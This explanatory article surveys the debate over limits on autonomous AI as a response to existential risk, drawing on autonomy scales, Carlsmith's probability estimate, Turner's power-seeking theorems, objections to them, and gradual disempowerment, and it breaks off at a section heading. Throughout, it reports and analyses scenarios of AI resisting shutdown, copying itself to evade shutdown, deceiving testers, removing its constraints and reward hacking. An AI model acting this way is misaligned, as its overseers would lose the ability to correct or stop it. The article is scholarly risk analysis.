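# Human-centred constraints on autonomous systems as a response to existential threat

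## Autonomous systems, existential threats and human-centred constraints

Human-centred constraints on autonomous systems are limits on a machine's goals, actions, access, speed or deployment that protect people and their power to decide. Some researchers want such limits because they think machines able to act without human direction could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Other researchers agree about the danger but favour a different remedy, and some doubt that the danger exists. Part of the disagreement arises because engineers, philosophers and AI researchers mean different things by "autonomous".

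### Automation and autonomy

A thermostat is an example of automation. It follows a fixed rule, switching on the heating when the room gets too cold, and does a job that somebody once did by tending a stove. The FAA's *Automation* (2003) defines the term in much this way, as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The document is a chapter of the American aviation regulator's standard on human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together.

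A self-driving car is autonomous because, once its passenger names a destination, it chooses the lane, the speed and when to overtake, in situations its designers could not have listed in advance. Factory robots avoid that difficulty because, as the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig noted in *Fully autonomous AI* (2019), people have carefully prepared the assembly line around them.

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. An AI agent is an autonomous system that runs on an AI model (now usually a language model, like those behind chatbots) and that plans and acts through software tools. There is no sharp line between autonomy and automation. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, and adds that autonomy often relies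 on automation. NASA's definition also allows an autonomous system to include people, so a spacecraft and its crew could together count as autonomous.

In all these cases somebody else supplies the goal. Some definitions of autonomy are stricter. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), reserves the term for a system that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. Philosophers have long used the word in a similarly strict way. *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) describes the philosophical sense of autonomy as the capacity to "give oneself the law", or to decide one's own goal or principle of action.

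In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler distinguishes two senses of the term. In the milder sense, a machine is autonomous if people cede significant control to it within some domain, as they do with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. In the stronger sense, it generates its own goals, and a *fully* autonomous agent would have to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. Wheeler thinks the familiar story of a superintelligent machine that turns against human interests requires an agent that is autonomous in the stronger sense.

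### Three scales of autonomy

Most authors treat autonomy as a matter of degree. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), for instance, sets out six levels along a continuous scale, from automating repetitive tasks to complete autonomy. Three scales matter most for the debate over limits, and they measure different things.

The first comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They divided the work between operator and computer into ten levels:

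- At level 1 the person does everything.
- At levels 2 to 4 the computer helps with the choice, first by listing options and later by recommending one.
- At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves.
- At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time.
- At levels 7 to 9 it does the whole job, and the levels differ in how far the person can count on hearing about it afterwards.
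- At level 10 the computer decides and acts without the person.

Sheridan and Verplank did not expect undersea robots to reach the top of the scale soon, because engineers lacked both the devices and the understanding to build such robots. The scale also combines different kinds of autonomy in one number. A machine might gather information entirely by itself yet need permission for every action, so Sheridan and two colleagues later rated four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

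In *High autonomy systems*, the engineer Bernard Zeigler (1990) treated autonomy as a design goal that needs both control theory and AI. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) describes his scale, which has only three levels. A level 1 system achieves the objectives that someone sets for it, a level 2 system can also adapt to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. Zeigler's top level therefore depends on where the objectives come from, whereas Sheridan and Verplank asked how much the operator still does.

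The newest of the three deals with software. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade AI agents by how much of a program's course the AI model determines. An office assistant that handles email can illustrate their five levels:

- **Simple processor.** The model has no effect on program flow. It summarises a message and the program prints the summary.
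- **Router.** The model picks between paths that a programmer wrote, such as sending a message to sales or to complaints.
- **Tool call.** The model chooses a tool and fills in the details, say the calendar and a date.
- **Multi-step agent.** The model decides which step comes next and whether to continue, so it can keep writing to people until it has arranged the meeting.
- **Fully autonomous agent.** The model writes new code and runs it.

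Mitchell and colleagues also list who holds control at each level. At the fourth level, people still determine which functions exist, while the system determines which to use, when and how. The system is the only controller listed at the fifth.

### What "fully autonomous" means

Adewumi and colleagues apply the phrase to a system at Zeigler's level 3 that operates without responsible human oversight, while Mitchell and colleagues apply it to a different set of systems, those that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints.

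If a shopkeeper asks an agent for a sales forecast and the agent writes and runs a program to produce it, the agent is at the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' table. It is at level 1 on Zeigler's scale, or level 2 if it can cope with a damaged data file, because the shopkeeper set the objective. A trading system that develops its own objectives but can act only by choosing from a fixed menu of orders is at level 3 on Zeigler's scale. Adewumi and colleagues would call it fully autonomous if no responsible person oversaw it, but Mitchell and colleagues would class it as a multi-step agent, one level below the top.

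Mitchell and colleagues' definition is also somewhat loose. Their prose includes the phrase "beyond predefined constraints", but their table requires only that the model create and execute new code. A coding agent that works inside a sealed-off test computer fits the table's description but arguably not the one in the prose. Programmers use agents that write and run code every day, so a ban based on the table would cover a large class of existing products, far more than a ban based on the prose.

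Engineers commonly use "full autonomy" in another sense. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) defines it as a machine performing every function that autonomy involves without human assistance, and gives level 5 on the car industry's scale as its example. A level 5 car is fully autonomous in this sense, but it still goes where its passenger tells it to go. Whether "full autonomy" is dangerous therefore depends heavily on which definition is used.

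### In, on and out of the loop

A simpler vocabulary describes the person's role. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for a person's decision before it acts, as at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, which is roughly their level 6. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody reviews the action or can stop it in time. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place because any report comes after the action, and is useful only if someone can still undo the result.

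A mechanical arm that engineers at MIT were developing in the late 1970s shows what being on the loop involves. The operator could store a routine for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a certain force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned it again. While the routine ran, the operator could take over immediately by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

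That arrangement works when the arm is slow and the operator is paying attention, but automation tends to make operators less attentive. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Human factors researchers also describe "out-of-the-loop" problems, in which people who are officially in charge lose track of what the machine is doing and perform badly when they have to take over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored levels between all-human and all-machine control, which researchers had proposed to keep operators involved. A job title that puts someone on the loop is therefore weak evidence that the person could intervene.

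### Three existential endpoints

The dangers in this debate are larger than a crashed car or a failed power grid. An existential catastrophe, as most of its students use the term, permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential or drastically curtails it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide it into three endpoints:

- **Human extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
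- **Irreversible civilisational collapse:** people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent human disempowerment:** humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future, along with any realistic means of regaining it. People might still be numerous, healthy and rich.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that badly specified objectives, harmful human use, careless organisations and competitive pressure could all contribute to existential threats, and that even a system with little autonomy could help a malicious user. None of these requires a hostile machine, so their account is broader than Wheeler's scenario of a machine with its own life-plan.

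Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment all require more than severe harm. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an argument for extinction needs a further mechanism that would reach the survivors. Collapse can last for centuries and still be reversible, and a society's failure to recover by a given date does not prove that it never will. Handing decisions to machines is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep a practical way to take the decisions back. In each case, permanence is the hard part to establish, and evidence of immediate damage is not enough to establish it.

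Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation into a formula. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, let $E$ be the arrival of at least one of the three endpoints, and let $Q$ be the probability that humanity avoids all of them given that the catastrophe happens. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)(1-Q) + P(E \text{ without } C).$$

With invented numbers, if the catastrophe had a 10% chance and humanity had a 95% chance of avoiding every endpoint after it, the first term would be 0.5%. The second term covers routes without a catastrophe, especially a slow transfer of authority that people find they can no longer reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate neither term. The formula is still useful because it shows that someone could think an AI catastrophe fairly likely but an existential one unlikely, or could worry mainly about an existential outcome without a preceding catastrophe.

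### Kinds of constraint

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics (1942) forbade a robot to injure a human being, required it to obey orders, and let it protect itself only where that did not conflict with the other two laws. Real proposals for limiting autonomous machines go beyond rules of conduct, partly because a machine's danger also depends on other factors. Sienicki and Sienicki separate *capability* (what a system can do), *autonomy* (how far it chooses and carries out actions with limited human intervention) and *access* (what it can reach, such as tools and accounts). A highly capable system may work under close supervision, and a less capable one may have broad permissions, so people can restrict a system's autonomy or access without making it less capable.

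The table sorts constraints by what they limit, using the invented example of an AI agent that pays a company's invoices. The last column lists the designer who builds the system, the operator who runs it and the regulator who makes rules for both.

| Limit on | Example | Who might apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Training gives the agent a disposition to accept correction from staff, even if invoices then go unpaid | Designer |
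| Actions | Any payment above a fixed sum needs a manager's approval | Operator |
| Access | The agent can use the invoice account and has no password for the payroll | Operator |
| Speed | The agent makes at most twenty payments an hour, so that a clerk can check them | Designer or operator |
| Deployment | No firm may use such agents for pension funds before an inspector has approved them | Regulator |

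The last column could be different. A regulator might require the speed limit, and then the designer would have to build it in and the operator would have to leave it switched on.

Human-centred constraints have been proposed for autonomous weapons. Adewumi and colleagues cite the roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose conditions for meaningful human control include keeping the power to suspend an attack. Control is meaningful, roughly, if a system responds to human reasons and people who understand it are answerable for its acts. The military operator must meet Sharkey's condition, which limits actions. Adewumi and colleagues also cite an open letter, signed by more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers among others, that calls for a ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control. Such a ban would limit deployment, and only governments could impose it.

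These limits can fail in different ways. A limit on goals is built into the machine and works only if the designer instilled it successfully. A limit on access applies whatever the machine's goals are, as long as the barrier holds. Limits on speed are closely tied to human supervision, because nobody can supervise a process that finishes before a person can react.

### Five positions

Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, calls for people to impose limits on autonomous systems. Mitchell and colleagues and Adewumi and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous systems, and other writers would extend the prohibition to superintelligence, or systems far more able than people at almost all intellectual tasks. Others think designers can automate a great deal and still leave people in control. Some AI researchers would instead build machines that defer to people and accept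 correction and shutdown. Some critics think the existential threat, or the proposed remedy, is misconceived.

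## Why autonomous systems might threaten humanity's survival or self-rule

The argument that autonomous systems could end humanity, or permanently take away its control over its future, usually rests on five claims. First, people will build machines that plan and act at least as well as the best humans in areas that confer power. Second, some of those machines will pursue goals that nobody intended. Third, whatever those goals are, they will give the machines reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Fourth, people will try to correct the machines and fail. Fifth, that failure will be permanent. Someone can accept several of these claims and still reject the conclusion, and much of the dispute is about whether unintended goals would lead machines to seek power in dangerous ways.

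### Unintended goals and convergent means

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. His warning applies even to a machine that works perfectly, because it may have been given the wrong purpose.

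In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would tend to share some drives, such as to keep existing, keep their present goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) developed this idea into two theses. His orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants, so a very capable machine need not value anything that people value. His instrumental convergence thesis is that, for a wide range of final goals, sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

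A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more if it keeps running, and more still if it has extra computers. People who might switch it off are an obstacle, and they also use land and electricity that the computers could use. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested, with many hedges, that existential catastrophe might be the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine.

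In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an example with a more benevolent goal. A future superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The instruction left out nearly everything else that people care about.

Engineers now mostly train such systems instead of writing out their goals, and training can go wrong in at least two ways. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects small examples of both, although he rejects the larger argument. First, designers may reward the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Second, a goal that worked in training may fail elsewhere. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting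 keys, and when researchers put it where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

None of this requires consciousness or malice. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that resources and continued operation can help a system finish a task even when neither is a final goal, though whether a particular system acts accordingly depends on its design and the constraints around it. (Hancock's own route to the danger, which runs from learning to self-awareness, is different in this respect.)

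### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith (2021) makes the most explicit attempt to quantify the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considers systems that make and carry out plans, model the world accurately enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

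Carlsmith then gave a probability to each of six claims about the years up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Claim | Carlsmith's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
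| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in all | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two figures of 40% lower Carlsmith's overall estimate the most. He worried that safe systems would be difficult to build because developers select systems for measurable behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But he also thought that training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would reveal many problems unless the system was actively deceiving its testers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as claims to check against evidence, lists a precondition for such deception,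 which is that some systems are aware that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use.

Carlsmith noted that power-seeking systems could cause a trillion dollars of damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and still be very far from permanently ending human self-rule. Serious accidents also prompt people to act. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and societies have largely refrained from cloning humans. People could still fail to correct the problem if capabilities rose too quickly for anyone to learn from the accidents, if reckless developers outcompeted cautious ones, or if a system behaved well for years until the risk of detection no longer deterred it from misbehaving.

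The total is the product of the six figures, so changing one changes the total in the same proportion. Someone who is certain that the systems will be feasible by 2070 would replace 65% with 100% and get 7.9%. Someone who gives an 80% chance that safe versions would be difficult to build would get 10.3%. Someone who gives a 10% chance that trillion-dollar failures would grow into humanity's disempowerment would get 1.3%.

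Small disagreements compound if they all go in the same direction. Raising every figure except the last by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering the same figures by ten points gives 1.8%. So two people could be within 20 points of each other on every claim and still differ more than sixfold on the risk.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new figure, so it does not show which claims he now thought more likely.

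He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Splitting an argument into many steps can make the product too low, partly because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and partly because it is hard to fully imagine a world in which the earlier claims are true. The product also leaves out catastrophes that happen even though one of the claims is false, so he called it a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two. He also gave reasons the estimate could be too high. The people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it, and visions of the future this specific are generally wrong. The estimate is probably more useful for finding which claims people disagree about than for resolving those disagreements.

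### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Carlsmith argued informally that power would be useful to systems with problematic objectives. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove something similar mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, given by a *reward function* $R$. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that gets the agent as much reward as possible.

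Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state $s$,

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control where it starts. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit when future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

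Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently shut down can only get that one state's reward, which averages 1/2, so the state's power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states can choose the better reward, which averages 2/3, so having more options gives it more power in this sense.

The theorem comes from counting. In a simple example, an agent that values only its long-run average reward can either shut down for good or enter a room and stay forever in one of two spots. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so the agent shuts down in two cases and stays on in four. If the room had 99 spots, and all 100 outcomes had different rewards, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

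Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Start with any reward function and swap the rewards between states in every possible way. Roughly speaking, if the long-run outcomes open to an agent that stays on include a copy of those open to it after shutdown, then

$$N(\text{only staying on is optimal}) \ge N(\text{only shutdown is optimal}),$$

where $N$ counts the swapped versions. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, an agent can do much more by staying alive than by letting a ghost end the game, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including the many that have nothing to do with the game's real score.

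The assumptions are strong. They require an environment with finitely many states and the right kind of symmetry, an agent that fully observes its state, and an optimal policy. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, most real tasks are only partly observable, and even learned policies with superhuman performance are rarely optimal. "Most" also means most of the swapped reward functions, each counted once, rather than most of the systems that engineers will build.

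They conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. But they add that nobody yet understands formally whether or when an agent that seeks power in their sense tends to disempower others, so the theorem does not show that humans would lose control.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later removed the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extending the result to many decision procedures that someone can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a parameter, such as the goal. These include every procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's prediction about real trained systems, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies only insofar as they optimise the reward function they were trained on.

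### Objections from Gallow and Thorstad

Things that would be useful to have are not always worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources, since that would delay the delivery.

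Gallow tested the wider claim with decision theory. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, and modelled our ignorance of her desires by drawing them at random from all possible desires. He then asked which choices those desires would tend to make rational. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Even the bias towards keeping present desires is in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

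One objection to Gallow's results for one-off decisions is that they leave out the reason for convergence, which is to be in a better position for later decisions. His assumption that Sia's desires about one possible world reveal nothing about her desires about another also seems unrealistic, since most goals treat similar worlds similarly. Gallow replied to critics that his account of rationality is standard expected utility theory, and that anyone who dislikes how he assigns probabilities to possible desires should propose a better way. He does not know whether Sia would tend to favour a choice that gives her more options later, because more plans include that choice, which counts towards it, but it also leaves more to chance, which counts against it.

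Gallow's analysis seems right, and it makes catastrophe hard to infer from ignorance about a machine's goals. But it provides little reassurance about any real system, because nobody draws a real system's goals at random, and Gallow himself concludes that the subject needs more empirical work.

Thorstad mainly objects that the argument for catastrophe needs too strong a claim, namely that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Power might help with many goals, and agents might sometimes pursue it, without going that far. Most people want money, but they care about other things too, so few rob banks. A machine that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned without threatening anyone. A catastrophe would require a machine's makers to get its goals badly wrong in specific respects, such as how much weight it gives to human self-rule.

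He also raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. One is that resistance to shutdown matters only after an agent has started to pursue something terrible. Such resistance would explain why people could not stop the agent, but not why it had the terrible aim.

Another objection concerns how to count states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent can do things like count sheep there but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Adding Dreamland would then be an easy safety measure, so the threat would not last. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, which also undermines the original counting argument.

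Turner's later work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that outside the model, gaining power opens up many more outcomes to an agent. This is probably the best answer to Dreamland. The relevant outcomes would then be those that goals plausibly distinguish, and there are many more of these outside Dreamland. But this is an empirical claim about goals, which the theorem does not prove.

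Thorstad's remaining objection is that a system trained by its designers to accept shutdown is not necessarily lucky to have turned out that way. He compares this to his own preferences. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more swapped versions with criminal preferences, but it makes none of them more likely. Turner and colleagues accept part of this, since they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking.

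So the disagreement is about training, and Thorstad is more optimistic about it than Carlsmith. He gave the language model GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that capable systems will understand what people mean.

Carlsmith distinguished understanding a value from acting on it. A program built to lose at chess, for example, will not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even after it learns what people mean by "good". A model's answer in a conversation is also weak evidence of what it would do over a long task with real tools. Experiments on AI agents test this better.

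### From a dangerous system to a permanent loss

Even if some systems seek power, this supports only the early part of the argument. Sienicki and Sienicki analyse catastrophe as a series of links. Each link needs its own evidence, and a barrier might break any of them. If an agent that buys supplies for a shipping company copied itself to rented computers to avoid shutdown, for example, the later links would still need evidence.

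| Link | What someone would have to show | A possible barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour has serious effects | The copies control money, equipment or important decisions | Limits on payments and access |
| The effects spread widely | The copies reach other firms and essential services | Separate networks and different software |
| Intervention fails | Companies and governments notice too late or cannot act | Monitoring and tested shutdown procedures |
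| Civilisation suffers a catastrophe | The affected services are ones that societies cannot do without | Manual backups |
| The outcome is existential | Survivors cannot preserve or restore what they have lost | Surviving knowledge, supplies and institutions |

An experiment in which the agent copied itself would be evidence of dangerous behaviour worth taking seriously, but it would provide little evidence about whether governments would fail to intervene or survivors would fail to recover. Carlsmith's 40% estimate that power-seeking would grow into permanent disempowerment combines most of these steps, so anyone who finds it too high or too low could usefully say which step they disagree about.

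The links can also occur together or in a different order. Breaking a link that one route depends on reduces the risk from that route, but other routes may remain open. The same weakness may also affect several barriers at once. For example, if the monitoring system and the backups run on the same computers, one failure could disable both.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

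$$G(t)=C_{\text{AI}}(t)-C_{\text{control}}(t).$$

At time $t$, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the systems' consequential capabilities, and $C_{\text{control}}$ is the combined ability of developers, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, constrain and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control, the gap $G$ grows. But nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, and a growing gap does not by itself mean that control is inadequate, because the existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. A gap that stays constant may also be unsafe already.

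### Handing over control gradually

Humanity could also lose control without any machine seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. Wages have made up around 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending, which depends largely on those wages, is about 70% of it.

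If machines did nearly all the work, both supports would weaken. Workers would have less to spend, and strikes would lose their force. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, so as people lost economic influence, they would find it harder to defend their political influence. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that any system deceives its makers or plans a takeover.

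Competition pushes firms to hand decisions over to AI systems. If an AI system makes better and faster purchasing decisions than a manager, a firm that insists on human approval for every order will fall behind firms that do not. People also have less reason to train for a profession once they expect machines to take it over, which leaves fewer people who could take the work back.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and might even become richer, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. This might be hard to recognise as a disaster, since incomes and economic growth could look excellent. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

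The weakest claim is arguably that societies serve people mainly because they need human labour. Retired people in many countries draw pensions and have considerable political influence without doing paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners depend on an economy that other people still run, and that no society has ever tried to do without nearly all human labour. Both points are true, but the second also means that no historical case can test their prediction.

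According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long enough interruption could give people time to notice what they were losing and rebuild the institutions that protect it. People who see AI as a normal technology expect it to spread slowly even without an interruption.

Here too, a claim of permanence needs separate evidence, because people can sometimes take back authority they have handed over. A government that lets software allocate hospital beds can take back that decision if it still has the legal power, staff who know how to do the job, and records they can understand. If the staff have gone and the hospitals cannot operate without the software, the legal power may be of little use.

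The gradual route also affects which limits might help. Training every system to do what its designers intend would address Russell's cancer example, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment. For example, a company can lose all its staff who know how to pay invoices even if the agent that took over the task stays within its spending limits and accepts every correction.

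## Hancock and the human factors case for imposing limits

Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, came to existential threats through studying how people work with machines. He thinks people should build limits into autonomous systems while they still can, but doubts that they will. Between 2014 and 2023 his concern shifted from which tasks machines should take over to whether anyone will still need people to work at all.

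### From choosing what to automate to imposing limits

In *Automation: how much is too much?* (2014), Hancock complained that people still mostly asked whether designers could automate a task, when they should ask whether designers ought to. He suggested that automating every technical function would eventually ruin the quality of human life, and he discussed tasks and pastimes that people might keep for themselves. His answer to the question in his title was "it depends", which makes each decision about what to automate important. His argument applies even to safe machines, since a safe robot that cooked every family's dinner could still take away something people value.

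Two years later, Hancock was writing about survival. *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems*, by Brill, Bliss and colleagues, sets out the positions of a 2016 conference panel on which he spoke. Hancock defined an automated system as one that follows largely fixed steps, usually over and over, to reach one of a few outcomes that its designers foresaw. He defined an autonomous system as one that learns from its work and surroundings and permanently changes what it can do, so its actions become harder to predict over time.

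Hancock counts a machine as autonomous only if it keeps changing, so a self-driving car whose software stays the same between updates does not qualify, though an email filter that keeps learning from its user's corrections arguably does. An AI agent is a borderline case because its developers usually stop training the model before release, but the agent may save notes for later use, and the developers may train the next version on records of its work. Hancock's warning about growing unpredictability applies most directly to machines that keep learning while in use.

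Hancock sees automation as an earlier stage in the development of autonomous systems, and compares this development to the evolution of species. But machines can change much faster, partly because they can directly pass on what they have learned. He expects them to outpace human evolution by "many orders of magnitude", so he thinks designers need to set boundaries immediately.

Hancock repeated the appeal in *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), calling for constraints that favour humans to be "designed, programmed, promulgated and imposed". The first two verbs seem to describe work for engineers, while the other two require someone who can publish and enforce rules. He also asked human factors practitioners to put users' concerns ahead of technical and financial motives.

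The four verbs do not specify which limits to choose. One candidate is a limit on speed. Hancock noted in 2023 that machines need not act at a pace people can follow unless someone builds in that constraint, and that nobody was doing so.

Some safety measures constrain the person instead of the machine. Brill, who organised the 2016 panel, described two cars of the time. A team had crossed the United States in a Tesla with the autopilot engaged 96% of the time, at speeds approaching 90 miles an hour on some stretches. A cap on the autopilot's speed would have been a human-centred constraint. Google's latest experimental car had no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers could not interfere with the automation, but they could not take over from it either, which was closer to the reverse of a human-centred constraint. Google's engineers had taken control of earlier test cars 341 times in 14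 months, and in about a fifth of those cases the automation had shown poor judgement.

By 2023 Hancock doubted that people would keep a central place in work. He described operators moving from direct control to remote supervision, and eventually out of every control loop, perhaps including maintenance and design. He explained this largely in economic terms, arguing that employers care what work costs, not who or what does it, so they replace people when machines become cheaper. He cited mines without miners and dairy farms without farmers, and observed that nobody had voted for either.

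Companies also redesign workplaces to suit machines, which makes it easier to replace more workers. People then get used to the result, and hardly anyone now notices, for example, that lifts have no operators.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Hancock therefore describes a loss of control that does not require machines to attack. But his evidence is mostly a series of occupations that machines have taken over, which does not show that they will take over nearly all the others. He also wrote the 2023 paper to provoke, and remarked in it that balanced arguments attract little attention. Hancock had earlier argued for limits that favour humans, and he later questioned whether humans still have priority. The two positions are compatible if the earlier one recommends how designers should treat people and the later one describes how economies treat them.

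### Isles of autonomy and the autonomy paradox

Hancock has called the present stage of development "isles of autonomy". Harper, in *The Intentions of Washing Machines*, explains that the phrase alludes to machines that are autonomous only at particular moments, while people control and manage them the rest of the time. A robot vacuum cleaner chooses its own path across the carpet, but a person buys it, switches it on and repairs it. If other machines took over the buying, scheduling and repairs, each would add a little autonomy, and eventually no person might be involved between one cleaning and the next.

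In Hancock's "autonomy paradox", companies promote advanced AI as a way to give people more autonomy, yet human autonomy tends to shrink as machine autonomy grows. A driver with a navigation app, for example, doesn't have to read maps, but after ten years may be unable to cross the city without the app. Hancock says this is a general tendency, and that not every gain for machines is a loss for people. That qualification is necessary because a self-driving car can add to a blind passenger's autonomy by making journeys possible that weren't before. Whether people lose autonomy seems to depend a lot on whether they can still refuse the machine's help.

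Hancock has never expected society to act on his advice. In 2016 he put this down to "the vacuity of the human species", which is more an insult than an explanation. He was more specific in 2023:

- Companies adopt human-centred design when it helps their profits and drop it when it seems to threaten them.
- Professional standards take too long to write.
- Machines will obstruct laws that put humans first, initially for reasons that sound sensible, such as safety and productivity.
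- An AGI, a system as able as people across most intellectual tasks, would work to remove its constraints and would most likely win, perhaps far too quickly for anyone to notice.

As a test of his pessimism, Hancock also predicted that AI developers would not carry out the pause that an open letter had just requested. They did not pause, but this does little to support his pessimism, since people who disagreed with him about nearly everything else could have made the same prediction.

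Governments could in principle overcome commercial pressure and the slow development of standards. But if machines can instantly defeat any limit, there is no point in imposing one. Hancock's appeal makes sense only before machines can do that, which is presumably why he so strongly emphasizes acting early.

### Whether the case needs self-aware machines

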